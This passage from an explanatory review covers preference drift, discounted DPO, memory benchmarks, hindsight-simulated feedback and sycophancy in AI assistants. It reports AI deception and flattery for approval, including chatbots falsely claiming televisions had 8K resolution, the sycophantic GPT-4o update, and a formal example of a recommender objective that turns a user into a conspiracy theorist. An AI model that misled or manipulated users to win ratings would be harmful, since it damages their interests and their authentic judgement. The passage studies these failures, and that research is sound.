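The researchers then split participants at the median on both measures. Of the 404, 147 were stable on both, 153 were unstable on both, and 104 were stable on only one. Those with stable answers gradually relied on fewer facts. They may have been getting tired and taking shortcuts, in which case an AI should learn from their earlier judgements. Or they may have learned through practice what mattered most to them, which would make the later judgements a better guide.

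The 55 people with unstable answers but stable models kept using many facts with similar weights, which looks like noise around a fixed set of values. The group that was unstable on both measures changed its weights considerably and answered faster than those 55. These participants could have been revising their values or answering carelessly. The reported correlation in this group between session number and the size of the shift was 0.74, but this is weak evidence for either explanation because the measure adds up squared changes and so can only rise.

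Unstable participants were harder to predict. The researchers trained a separate neural network on each person's choices, using the Bradley–Terry formula. These networks' error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. The gap was 5 points for a version of GPT-2 trained on everyone's choices together, but GPT-2 made more errors than the individual networks in every group. (*Moral Change or Noise?* gives the range as "5-16%", but differences between error rates are percentage points.) Some of the gap is unavoidable because no model can predict the random part of an answer.

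The researchers also trained a model on one session and used it to predict the later ones. For people who were unstable on both measures, errors rose with the number of comparisons since training, and the rise was clear for three of the four starting sessions. Constant noise would keep errors high but wouldn't make them rise, so within about a week either these people's weights were changing or they were getting more careless. The participants were members of the public judging invented patients. Doctors might be steadier, and changes over several years would probably be larger.

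### What choices leave out

More choices would help distinguish noise from lasting change. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 5% chance that Alice has switched from choosing salad nine times in ten to choosing burgers nine times in ten. One burger raises that probability to 32%, a second in a row to 81%, and a third to 97%. But if she had chosen salad only six times in ten before the switch and burgers six times in ten after it, the assistant would need about 22 times as many choices, on average, to gather equally strong evidence. People reverse themselves most often when their preferences are weak, and those reversals are the least informative.

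Even unlimited choices may not show why a lasting change happened. Let the advantage of salad over a burger be

$$p\,v - e,$$

where $p$ is the chance Alice assigns to burgers making her ill, $v$ is how much she would mind, and $e$ is the extra enjoyment a burger gives her. At first $p = 0.5$, $v = 8$ and $e = 2$. The advantage is 2, so she picks salad 88% of the time. If her doctor's news halves $p$ to 0.25, the advantage falls to 0 and she picks salad half the time. Exactly the same happens if $p$ stays at 0.5 and $v$ falls to 4 because she minds illness less. No number of ordinary lunches can tell the two cases apart.

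If the doctor's news turned out to be wrong, Alice would go back to salad only if her beliefs, rather than her values, had changed. An assistant that had recorded only her lunches could not predict whether she would.

*Moral Change or Noise?* therefore recommends collecting people's reasons as well as their choices. Reasons are imperfect evidence too, since the researchers found that the facts participants reported using did not always match those their choices implied. But if Alice mentions her test results, the assistant at least has a specific fact to check.

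### Giving recent choices more weight

Developers who cannot find out why preferences changed can still decide to trust recent choices more. *Right Now, Wrong Then* does this by letting the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula depend on time:

$$P(a \succ b \mid x, t) = \sigma\big(r(x,a,t) - r(x,b,t)\big).$$

The aim is to estimate the reward now, at time $T$, from choices made at earlier times $t_i$. Let $a_i$ be the answer that a person preferred to $b_i$. The method uses the ordinary loss but multiplies each choice's contribution by a discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, once for each period that has passed:

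$$L(r) = -\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1} \ln \sigma\big(r(x_i,a_i,T) - r(x_i,b_i,T)\big).$$

Choices from the latest period, $T-1$, have a weight of 1. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, all choices count equally and the ordinary loss returns.

To train a language model directly, the researchers made the same substitution as in DPO. They replaced each reward with $\beta \ln \frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)}$, leaving out a term that is the same for both answers and so cancels:

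$$L(\pi) = -\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1} \ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_i \mid x_i)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(b_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b_i \mid x_i)}\right).$$

The method, called non-stationary DPO, is ordinary DPO with a weight on each example.

Suppose Alice chooses salad seven periods in a row and then a burger in the next three. The loss is lowest when the predicted probability of salad equals salad's share of the total weight. With equal weights, that share is 70%. With $\gamma = 0.7$, the three burgers have weights of 1, 0.7 and 0.49, totaling 2.19. The seven salads have weights from 0.343 down to 0.040, totaling about 1.05. Salad's share is then $1.05/3.24$, or about 32%, so the model predicts that Alice will usually want a burger.

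The researchers tested non-stationary DPO on Llama 2, an open language model with seven billion parameters, using only simulated drift. In one test, they took survey answers about global issues and gradually replaced American opinions with those from Germany, Japan or Brazil over 100 periods. Non-stationary DPO predicted the final opinions with more than 60% accuracy, compared with about 55% for standard methods. Adding the period to the prompt made no meaningful difference, which suggests that developers can't solve the problem with a date alone.

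In other tests, the researchers labelled the earlier data with one reward model and the later data with another. Their method's advantage over standard methods reached about 20 percentage points when the switch came late and affected most of the labels. With no drift, their method and the standard ones did equally well.

The researchers built the test data so that newer labels were the right ones, so these tests show only that the method works in that case. They also chose $\gamma$ using information a developer wouldn't have. In one set of experiments they calculated it from the date of the switch, and the theoretical guarantee assumes a known limit on the total amount of drift. A precise value may not matter much, since accuracy in a small synthetic test stayed above 80% for any $\gamma$ from 0.5 to 0.97. The guarantee is also weaker than the one for fixed preferences. With a given amount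 of drift, halving the bound on lost reward takes about sixteen times as many comparisons, instead of four times as many when preferences are fixed.

### The price of forgetting

Suppose Alice hasn't changed, and has always picked salad at random 70% of the time. Then the three burgers at the end were chance, and the discounted estimate of 32% is far too low. With $\gamma = 0.7$, however many choices Alice makes, the estimate is never more precise than one from about 5.7 equally weighted choices. It will keep fluctuating around 70% with a typical error of 19 percentage points. Weighting 100 choices equally would reduce that error to under 5 points.

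Discounting also weakens preferences that Alice has no reason to repeat. If she said in the first of the ten periods that she couldn't eat nuts, that example now has 4% of the weight of a new one and barely affects training. This happens when a method discounts every preference at the same rate, whether it concerns an allergy or a choice of lunch.

Discounting older comparisons does much less harm when developers pool data from many people. In the test without drift, there were about 100 comparisons per period and $\gamma$ was 0.95, so the weighted data were worth roughly 3,900 of the 10,000 comparisons, which is still plenty. An assistant learning about one person has far fewer comparisons.

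How fast to forget should depend on how often preferences change. In *PersonaMem-v3*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,554 sustained patterns of interest over 30 days in 200 synthetic users, whose histories combined the anonymised social media activity of real people. In 77% of the patterns, the user kept returning to the same category. Interest faded in 13%, grew in 8%, and appeared as a brief burst in 1%. Rapid forgetting would therefore be a mistake for most of these interests, at least over a month. The figures may overstate stability, though, because feeds tend to show people more of what they have already engaged with.

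### An assistant anchored to the past

Forgetting too slowly has a cost as well, particularly if the assistant influences its user. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, built a mathematical model of this at Google DeepMind. The user's values are $V$, the assistant's model of those values is $M$, and $E$ is the set of values that would best suit current social conditions. Each is a point in the same space, and for one user without any friends they move as follows:

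$$\frac{dV}{dt} = \alpha(M-V) + w(E-V), \qquad \frac{dM}{dt} = \lambda(V-M).$$

The user learns from the environment at rate $w$, while the assistant pulls the user towards its own model, $M$, with strength $\alpha$. The paper calls $\alpha$ "alignment strength", but it holds the user to the past, because $M$ reflects values the user held earlier. The assistant updates $M$ at rate $\lambda$. In discrete time, this update gives the same kind of weighted average as discounting, with $\gamma = 1 - \lambda$.

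Suppose social conditions change at a constant speed $s$. Eventually $V$ and $M$ move at that speed too, each some distance behind. The second equation then gives a gap of $s/\lambda$ between user and assistant. Putting this into the first equation gives the user's distance from current conditions:

$$\text{user's lag} = \frac{s}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right).$$

With the paper's default values of $s = 0.002$ and $w = 0.05$, a user with no assistant lags by 0.04. An assistant with $\alpha = \lambda = 0.1$ doubles the lag to 0.08, and raising $\alpha$ to 0.5 triples that to 0.24. Raising $\lambda$ to 0.5 as well brings the lag back to 0.08, so a strong anchor does less harm if the assistant keeps its model up to date.

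Tomašev and colleagues prove that the total loss always rises with $\alpha$. This loss is an average of the squared lags of the user and the assistant, weighted by how much the user relies on the assistant. The user may not notice the rise, because the gap between user and assistant, $s/\lambda$, does not depend on $\alpha$, so the assistant seems just as accurate when both have fallen far behind. In simulations of a sudden, large change in conditions, users with a weak anchor recovered quickly, while users with a strong anchor stayed far from the new conditions and kept using their assistants heavily. This is a form of lock-in, in which the preferences held when the objective was learned become entrenched.

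The result follows fairly directly from the assumptions that the assistant can only pull users backwards and that moving towards current conditions is good by definition. Real norms can get worse, and the paper acknowledges that resisting social change is sometimes morally necessary. The proof also leaves out random fluctuations, so it shows no downside to fast updating. In practice, an assistant that updates quickly will follow noise, and the paper warns that the assistant's model of the user may start to swing back and forth.

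The proposed remedy weakens the anchor and speeds up learning whenever the user is far from $E$. This works well in simulation, where $E$ is available to the program. An actual assistant would have to decide which values suit current conditions, and it has no obvious way to do so.

### Testing assistants that remember

Many assistants now keep a memory of their users, which makes it possible to test whether an assistant adjusts when a user's preferences change. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) gives the example of a user who has grown bored of Christopher Nolan's films and should now get a recommendation for *The Grand Budapest Hotel*. An assistant that remembers only the earlier enthusiasm will recommend another Nolan film.

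*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) followed 160 people for 13 weeks to find out how often such changes happen. Participants described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks and rated six preferences it might affect on a seven-point scale. Two weeks later they rated the same preferences again. After 17.5% of the experiences that went ahead, two to five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points. With a threshold of one point, the figure was 70%.

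Some of that movement is surely noise. The calculation leaves out events that participants cancelled or postponed, so it doesn't show how far ratings move when nothing has happened. Most participants worked in data annotation or AI training, and nearly all were under 40.

Li and colleagues used these figures to set the rate of change for 360 simulated users, each with about six months of conversations. The users mention a life event but not the preference it changed. One user likes philosophical discussion in the form of questions, then becomes a chief executive and wants direct advice. Later she asks whether it is better to be respected or liked, and the model being tested must choose among five replies, one of which suits her old preference.

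The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, chose correctly 52.8% of the time. On average, models scored 25.1% when the preference had changed and 27.9% when it hadn't. When they were wrong about a changed preference, they chose the outdated reply 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly. This bias towards old preferences was consistent but small, and most of the errors had other causes. Scores were low partly because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models had got wrong without seeing the history.

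A follow-up with two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, separates remembering from updating more clearly. Given only the relevant conversations, the models scored 27% and 58%, no better than with the full history. When Li and colleagues added one sentence in which the user stated the change, the scores rose by 22 and 11 points. The models often failed to draw the intended conclusion from the evidence they were given.

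People didn't always infer the intended preference either. Three annotators saw the earlier preference and the conversation about the life event, then guessed the new preference. A majority chose the intended answer in 87% of 60 cases, and all three agreed on it in 70%. A new chief executive might still enjoy philosophical questions, and an assistant that assumed otherwise would be relying on a stereotype.

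Memory systems did not solve this problem. Many search past conversations for passages similar to the current question, but news of a promotion doesn't resemble a question about respect. One standard search method found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of questions, slightly less often than random selection would have. Letting the two newer models write their own notes also lowered their scores, to 21.5% and 42%, even though they were instructed to record any changed preference.

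Notes did better in PersonaMem-v3, which tested preferences that naturally expire, such as an interest in cruises while planning a trip. GPT-5.5 with regularly rewritten notes scored about 80% and relied on an expired preference in 26% of cases. With Mem0, a commercial system that stores facts and retrieves those that seem relevant, it scored 57% and relied on an expired preference in 51% of cases. GPT-5.5 also helped write the simulated histories, which may have given it an advantage over other models but wouldn't explain the difference between its two memory systems.

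Rewriting notes involves the same trade-off as discounting. When users asked GPT-5.5 to find an old post from a vague description, it scored 49% with the full history and 6% with notes. Jiang and colleagues suggest that memories should record how recent a preference is, what evidence counts against it, and when it should stop applying.

*AlpsBench* (2026), which draws on real long-term conversations between people and chatbots, also found that current models had difficulty with preference drift. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) tested four memory systems with four language models and labelled each preference by user, context, attribute and time. Systems that searched past conversations rarely supplied the relevant preference when the assistant needed it. Memory kept in files helped the assistant choose correctly more often, but also led it to apply preferences in contexts where they didn't belong.

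When Alice mentions her good test results, the assistant could ask whether she still wants it to refuse her burgers. In the tests by Li and colleagues, a single sentence from the user helped more than any of the memory systems did. But the assistant has to recognise that the news might matter, and asking about every preference after every event would annoy users.

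## Approval now and regret later

Suppose Alice asks her assistant which of three restaurants near her office cook with little salt. It tells her that all three do, so she picks the cheapest and gives the answer five stars. The food turns out to be very salty. The next day, the assistant asks her to rate the same answer again, and she gives it one star. Alice wanted the same thing on both days, but her rating changed because she had learned that the food was salty.

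Alice gave five stars right after the answer, which is an immediate evaluation, and one star once she knew the consequences, which is a hindsight evaluation. RLHF relies mostly on immediate evaluations, so it can teach an assistant to give bad answers even if Alice's values never change and the reward model predicts her ratings perfectly.

### Foresight and hindsight

An immediate rating of advice includes a guess about how the advice will turn out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, point out that the advice itself can influence this guess. Let $\theta$ be a person's preferences, $z$ their state of mind after reading an answer, and $s$ the state of the world. Let $U(s,z;\theta)$ be the utility they will get on average if the world is in state $s$ and they act on $z$. The paper defines

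$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid z)}\big[U(s,z;\theta)\big], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim P}\big[U(s,z;\theta)\big].$$

In the foresight value, $s$ comes from the person's own beliefs, $b$, which depend on what the assistant told them, while in the hindsight value it comes from $P$, the predictions of a world model that was not given the conversation. Both values use the same preferences $\theta$. Both also include the state of mind $z$ in $U$, because advice is supposed to affect what people do.

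The paper's main example is a shopping chatbot. A customer needs a particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, and wants to pay as little as possible. Buying nothing has a utility of 0, and buying an item without the feature has a utility of −1. If the item has the feature, the utility is the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price paid.

In one conversation, a chatbot trained on immediate feedback said that two of the televisions had 8K resolution, but none did. An honest answer would have led the customer to buy nothing, for a utility of 0. Suppose the false answer makes the customer 90% sure of having found the cheapest suitable set. Its foresight value is then $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-1) = 0.8$, and its hindsight value is −1. By the Bradley–Terry formula, customers will prefer the false answer 69% of the time if asked straight away, but the honest one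 73% of the time once they know the outcome.

### Training on simulated outcomes

Waiting for real outcomes would be slow, and letting people suffer bad ones would be unethical. Liang and colleagues therefore propose reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). After each conversation, a simulated customer decides what to buy and a world model simulates the result. An evaluator then compares two conversations after seeing the simulated result of each. Training on these comparisons uses standard reinforcement learning or DPO.

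They tested the method on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses. The chatbot could see the price and eight features of each of three options, while the customer had to ask about them. A language model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, served as the customer, the evaluator and the world model. Training used 10,000 comparisons for each task.

With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while utility fell. For a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 chatbot trained with reinforcement learning on the shopping task, the average rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while average utility fell to −0.71. Every outcome except an unsuitable purchase scores at least 0, so at least 71% of the simulated customers must have bought something that lacked the feature they needed. With hindsight feedback, the average rating was 0.41 and average utility was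 0.18, a large improvement in utility, although a customer who ignored the chatbot and bought nothing would have scored 0. The restaurant and course tasks showed the same pattern.

Liang and colleagues also ran the shopping task with 200 people, using two versions of an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 chatbot trained with DPO. Participants received a requirement, questioned a chatbot, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement. Participants rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the item or return it. These choices determined the regret rate.

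| Chatbot trained on | Immediate rating | Hindsight rating | Utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Simulated hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

A developer who looked only at immediate ratings would have seen almost no difference between the chatbots and might have released the worse one. The researchers set the requirement, so a change in what participants wanted can't explain the drop from 3.74 to 2.65. Participants weren't spending their own money, however, and real customers might have checked the specifications more carefully.

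### How independent is the simulation?

Liang and colleagues argue that the world model doesn't have to be accurate. Its errors are independent of what the chatbot tells the customer, so the chatbot gains nothing by distorting them. In support, they replaced the 70-billion-parameter world model with the small chatbot's own underlying model, and utility still reached 0.12, compared with 0.18 before.

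This removes the incentive to create false expectations, but the assistant's answers still affect what people do, and therefore which outcomes get simulated. Suppose the world model wrongly predicts that juice fasts lower cholesterol. Nothing the assistant says to Alice can make that error worse, but if it persuades her to try a juice fast, the simulated outcome will be good and the assistant will earn a high rating. Training would find this advice just as it finds other outputs that exploit errors in a reward model.

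The shopping task left little room for such errors, because the product table listed whether a television had 8K resolution. The outcome of Alice's diet depends on whether she keeps to it, which may depend on how the assistant worded its advice. A simulator has to take that wording into account to predict the outcome, so persuasive wording may sway its prediction as easily as it sways Alice. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation*, a 2026 paper that simulates how people respond to recommendations, describes its simulator as a useful proxy for reward and not an oracle.

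People may also never learn about the options they missed. In one conversation, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but a chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only the $950 model, and the customer bought it. The utility was $770/950$, or about 0.81. The customer had no reason to complain, because they learned from the simulated outcome only that the dishwasher had adjustable racks. Liang and colleagues report this as a failure of partial hindsight, in which the evaluator learns only about the purchased item. They also tested a version in which the evaluator learns about every option. This is easy with three dishwashers, but it would be much harder to show Alice the other ways she could have spent a year.

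Some consequences also take a long time to appear. If a simulation stops after $N$ steps, the error in comparing two policies is at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ is now the weight a person gives each step relative to the one before, and $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards in a single step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the simulation must run for 43 steps before this limit falls below a tenth of the range of a single step's reward. A customer finds out about a television's resolution on the first evening, but a bad diet can take years to do its damage.

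### Sycophancy and the GPT-4o rollback

An assistant can also win immediate approval through sycophancy, the tendency to affirm a user's views even when the facts or sound judgement contradict them. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

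OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so the episode doesn't show how much the ratings alone contributed.

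Before launch, OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But the test relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it measured much the same short-term approval that training had rewarded. Averaging over users would also hide whether a system had learned to single out the most susceptible ones. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update because the user data was positive. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would block future launches over such concerns even when user tests look good.

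Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on a reward model makes sycophancy worse. In the simplest case, it depends on whether answers that agree with a user's false belief score higher than answers that correct it. Suppose the starting model agrees 30% of the time and every agreeing answer scores 0.5 higher. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta = 1$, the trained policy agrees 41% of the time, and with $\beta = 0.1$, 98%. If the correcting answers score 0.5 higher instead, training at $\beta = 0.1$ reduces agreement from 30% to 0.3%.

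To test whether reward models favor agreement, Shapira and colleagues had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of several factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the rest. The researchers propose subtracting just enough reward from agreeing answers to keep them as common as they were before training, which would be 0.5 in the example above. They have not tested this in a full training run, and it requires a reliable way to detect agreement with false claims.

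*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) complicates the idea that human approval is to blame. It graded answers from three public datasets of human preferences, separating agreement with sound claims from agreement with unsound ones. People preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in a dataset from Anthropic, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate, and preferring agreement in those cases does not teach a model to flatter.

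The datasets differed much more when users made invalid claims about morality or their dealings with other people. The preference for agreeable answers was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in Anthropic's dataset and −2.3 in Community Alignment. In Chatbot Arena, real users vote on answers to their own questions, so the result fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that reward models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because that person may believe the prompt's mistaken claim. This evidence is only suggestive, because the datasets differ in many other ways. If the conjecture is right, thumbs ratings are an especially risky source of reward, since they always come from the person who asked.

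*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in 13 versions of small open models, from before and after different stages of training. Base models, which are trained only to predict text, already shifted their answers towards a claim in the prompt, and shifted further when the claim was attributed to a professor than to an unreliable source. However, they mostly kept their answers when a user simply objected. Every version with further training gave up correct answers more often than its base model. This includes versions whose only further training was to imitate example answers, so preference training isn't necessary for the behaviour.

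Personalisation is a natural response to users who want different things. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* notes that no single default personality can suit 500 million weekly users. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. Placing a conversation with a different person there also raised it, while a long analytical text on another subject slightly lowered it. The memories that help an assistant keep up with Alice's preferences may also make it less likely to tell her she is wrong.

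### What people rate highly in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. It calls someone situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A transcript rarely reveals what someone really values, so the study mostly measured disempowerment potential, meaning that a conversation could plausibly have this effect. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each relevant conversation from "none" to "severe". On a test set, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's.

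Severe potential was rare. Anthropic's summary of the study gives these rates:

- Reality distortion, such as confirming a user's delusion, occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations.
- Value judgement distortion, in which a user relies on the assistant to decide what is right or wrong, occurred in about 1 in 2,100.
- Action distortion, in which a user hands over decisions across many parts of life, occurred in about 1 in 6,000.

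Personal subjects carried much more risk. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

The researchers then analysed more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, for all three types. The share was below average when there were signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted value judgement or taken an action that didn't fit their values. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message Claude wrote, then told Claude that the message hadn't sounded like them and that they wished they had trusted their intuition.

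The study compared ratings from different conversations and did not follow anyone from one rating to the next, so it does not show that the same people approved at first and regretted it later. The low ratings are also partly a result of the method, because an expression of regret was one of the main signs that a distortion had taken effect. People who acted on Claude's advice and were happy with the result would often not have been counted, and neither would people who regretted it and never came back to say so.

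The study also cannot show that disempowering answers caused the high ratings. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more challenging reply. People who ask for reassurance may give higher ratings in general. The share of conversations with disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether the models, the users or what users chose to rate had changed. They note that some people may really want to defer to an assistant, and that deferring is not harmful in itself.

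People who had adopted a false belief and seemed to have acted on it were the exception to the pattern of low ratings, and still gave more thumbs-up ratings than average. Most expressed no regret, even after losing money or ending relationships. People only correct an evaluation in hindsight if events expose the mistake, and someone who believes in a conspiracy can take almost any event as confirmation. If asked again a month later, these users might approve even more strongly.

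Users' high ratings of disempowering answers would matter less if developers' reward models did not reproduce them. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's reward models on 360 invented prompts designed to invite such answers. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers did not much change how often the chosen answer was disempowering. This suggests that careful training can keep a reward model from copying the bias in raw user ratings, although it did not teach this one to avoid disempowering answers.

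### Asking the same people again

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected two ratings of the same answer from the same person. Its browser extension, BITE, asks for a rating after a chatbot conversation on a subject such as travel or shopping. When the user later gets an email, such as a hotel booking, that is on the same subject and shares many words with the conversation, BITE asks them to reconsider their rating. Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, and users rated 71 of them a second time, on average 44 hours after the first rating.

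Participants revised their ratings of trust in an answer 40 times, lowering them 32 times and raising them eight times ($p = 0.045$). They lowered accuracy ratings in 20 of 23 revisions and clarity ratings in all 29. Relevance ratings were more mixed, with 36 lowered and 18 raised. One participant relied on a chatbot's answer when confidently telling colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned from one of them that the policy had been repealed. Another raised their relevance and accuracy ratings after reading several papers on the subject.

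Gebreegziabher and colleagues describe their study as exploratory. Of the five measures, only trust passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it would not pass after a standard correction for testing five measures. If most of the early ratings were high, some would have fallen by chance alone, because they had little room to rise. A matching email doesn't prove that someone acted on the chatbot's advice. The repeated questions may have made people more critical, and one participant said that they had. About 69% of the conversations concerned homework, and two days is too short to learn how most important decisions turn out. The study does show that it is practical to collect hindsight evaluations from real users, and that users have good reasons for some of their revisions.

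### Is the later judgement better?

In the workplace policy case, the participant's later rating is clearly better, because the participant had learned a fact directly relevant to whether the answer was correct and was still judging it by the same standard. Alice's second rating of the restaurant advice is better for the same reason.

Regret can also follow good advice. Suppose a traveller can buy insurance for $50, and there is a 5% chance of a problem that would otherwise cost $3,000. The average loss without insurance is $150, so a traveller who wants to keep average costs down should buy it. But 95% of travellers will come home without having needed it, and if they judge only by how their own trip went, they will prefer the advice to save the $50. A reward model fitted to those comparisons would score that advice about 2.9 higher than the advice to buy, and RLHF would teach the assistant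 to recommend travelling uninsured.

As in the Pell Grant example, collecting more comparisons would not correct this, because comparisons leave out how much is at stake. Evaluators would do better if a simulator showed them the whole range of likely outcomes and their probabilities, which one person's experience cannot provide. They could also judge whether the advice was reasonable given what anyone could have known at the time.

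People may also come to approve of bad advice. Someone who left a partner on an assistant's recommendation has a strong motive to believe the advice was right. Kanwal and Tran point out that the choice itself may also have changed the person's preferences. Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't separate better judgement from changed expectations or hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was more predictable than it was. They suggest comparing people's revised ratings with objective measures of outcomes. That would work for a hotel price or a homework answer, but there is no agreed measure of whether someone was right to leave a partner.

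Hindsight evaluation also assumes that the person judging the outcome still wants what they wanted when they asked. This held in the shopping study because the researchers fixed the requirement. It fails in the case where Alice's assistant soothed her out of her worries about her diet. She knows exactly what she is eating, and she sincerely gives the assistant five stars both at the time and in hindsight.

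## When the AI changes the preferences it is scored on

Nobody can tell from Alice's ratings, early or late, that her assistant soothed her until she stopped wanting a healthy diet. A model of this failure has to include the change in Alice as one of the effects of the assistant's behaviour.

### Rewards that can change

Reinforcement learning usually represents a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP lists the possible states of the world, the actions open to the system, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each step. Its reward function never changes. Carroll and colleagues let it change in a dynamic-reward MDP, or DR-MDP:

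$$M = \langle \mathcal{S}, \Theta, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, R_\theta \rangle.$$

- $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of possible states of the outside world.
- $\Theta$ is the set of cognitive states the person can be in. A cognitive state $\theta$ covers anything about the person that affects how they judge the system's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions the system can take.
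- $\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ is the probability that, after action $a_t$, the world moves to state $s_{t+1}$ and the person moves to cognitive state $\theta_{t+1}$.
- $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ is the reward that a person in cognitive state $\theta$ would give that step.

The system's action appears in $\mathcal{T}$, so it can change the person as well as the world. Each cognitive state also comes with its own evaluation of every step, including steps that happen while the person is in a different state. For example, the fast food that Alice later enjoys can be judged by the preferences she had when she first asked for help.

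Carroll and colleagues take $R_\theta$ to be whatever a good preference-learning method would infer from someone in state $\theta$. $R_\theta$ therefore includes the effects of moods and mistakes, as real reward models do, and a change in $\theta$ may be a change in the person's beliefs rather than their values.

Their main example is a man called Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing him conspiracy theories turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one. Doing nothing returns him to his natural state. He scores the two actions as follows:

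| Action | Bob in his natural state | Bob as a conspiracy theorist |
|---|---|---|
| Show conspiracy theories | −100 | +100 |
| Do nothing | +10 | −100 |

In his natural state, Bob wants the system never to show him this material, even if he later becomes a conspiracy theorist. Once he becomes one, he wants the system always to show it, even if he later stops believing. No policy scores best under both sets of preferences, so someone has to decide which preferences count.

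### Influence and the incentive to influence

To say that a system influenced Bob, one has to say what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues compare each policy $\pi$ with an inaction policy, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$, which does nothing at every step. Let $\xi^\theta = (\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1})$ be the sequence of a person's cognitive states over $H$ steps. A policy influences the person if

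$$\mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) \neq \mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}}).$$

If the system does nothing, Bob stays in his natural state, so any policy that turns him into a conspiracy theorist influences him. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy under it influences the person.

This definition of an incentive is broad. Suppose developers trained a system only to behave as randomly as possible. If its random behaviour changed what people want, the objective would count as creating an incentive for influence, even though it has nothing to do with people. Much of the earlier work used the word only when a system could score higher by changing the person. Carroll and colleagues chose the broader meaning because accidental changes can also do harm. Bob's case meets the narrower definition too, at least under some objectives.

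### Scoring each step by current preferences

One apparently reasonable objective adds up the scores Bob gives at the time, each from whatever cognitive state he is then in:

$$R_{\theta_0}(s_0, a_0, s_1) + R_{\theta_1}(s_1, a_1, s_2) + \dots + R_{\theta_{H-1}}(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1}, s_H).$$

Recommender systems trained with reinforcement learning do roughly this when they maximise total clicks, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

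Under this objective, showing Bob conspiracy theories yields a reward of $-100$ at the first step and $100$ at every later one, for a total of $100H - 200$. Doing nothing yields a total of $10H$.

| Number of steps | Always show conspiracy theories | Always do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

From three steps onwards, the best policy turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, although he strongly objected at the start.

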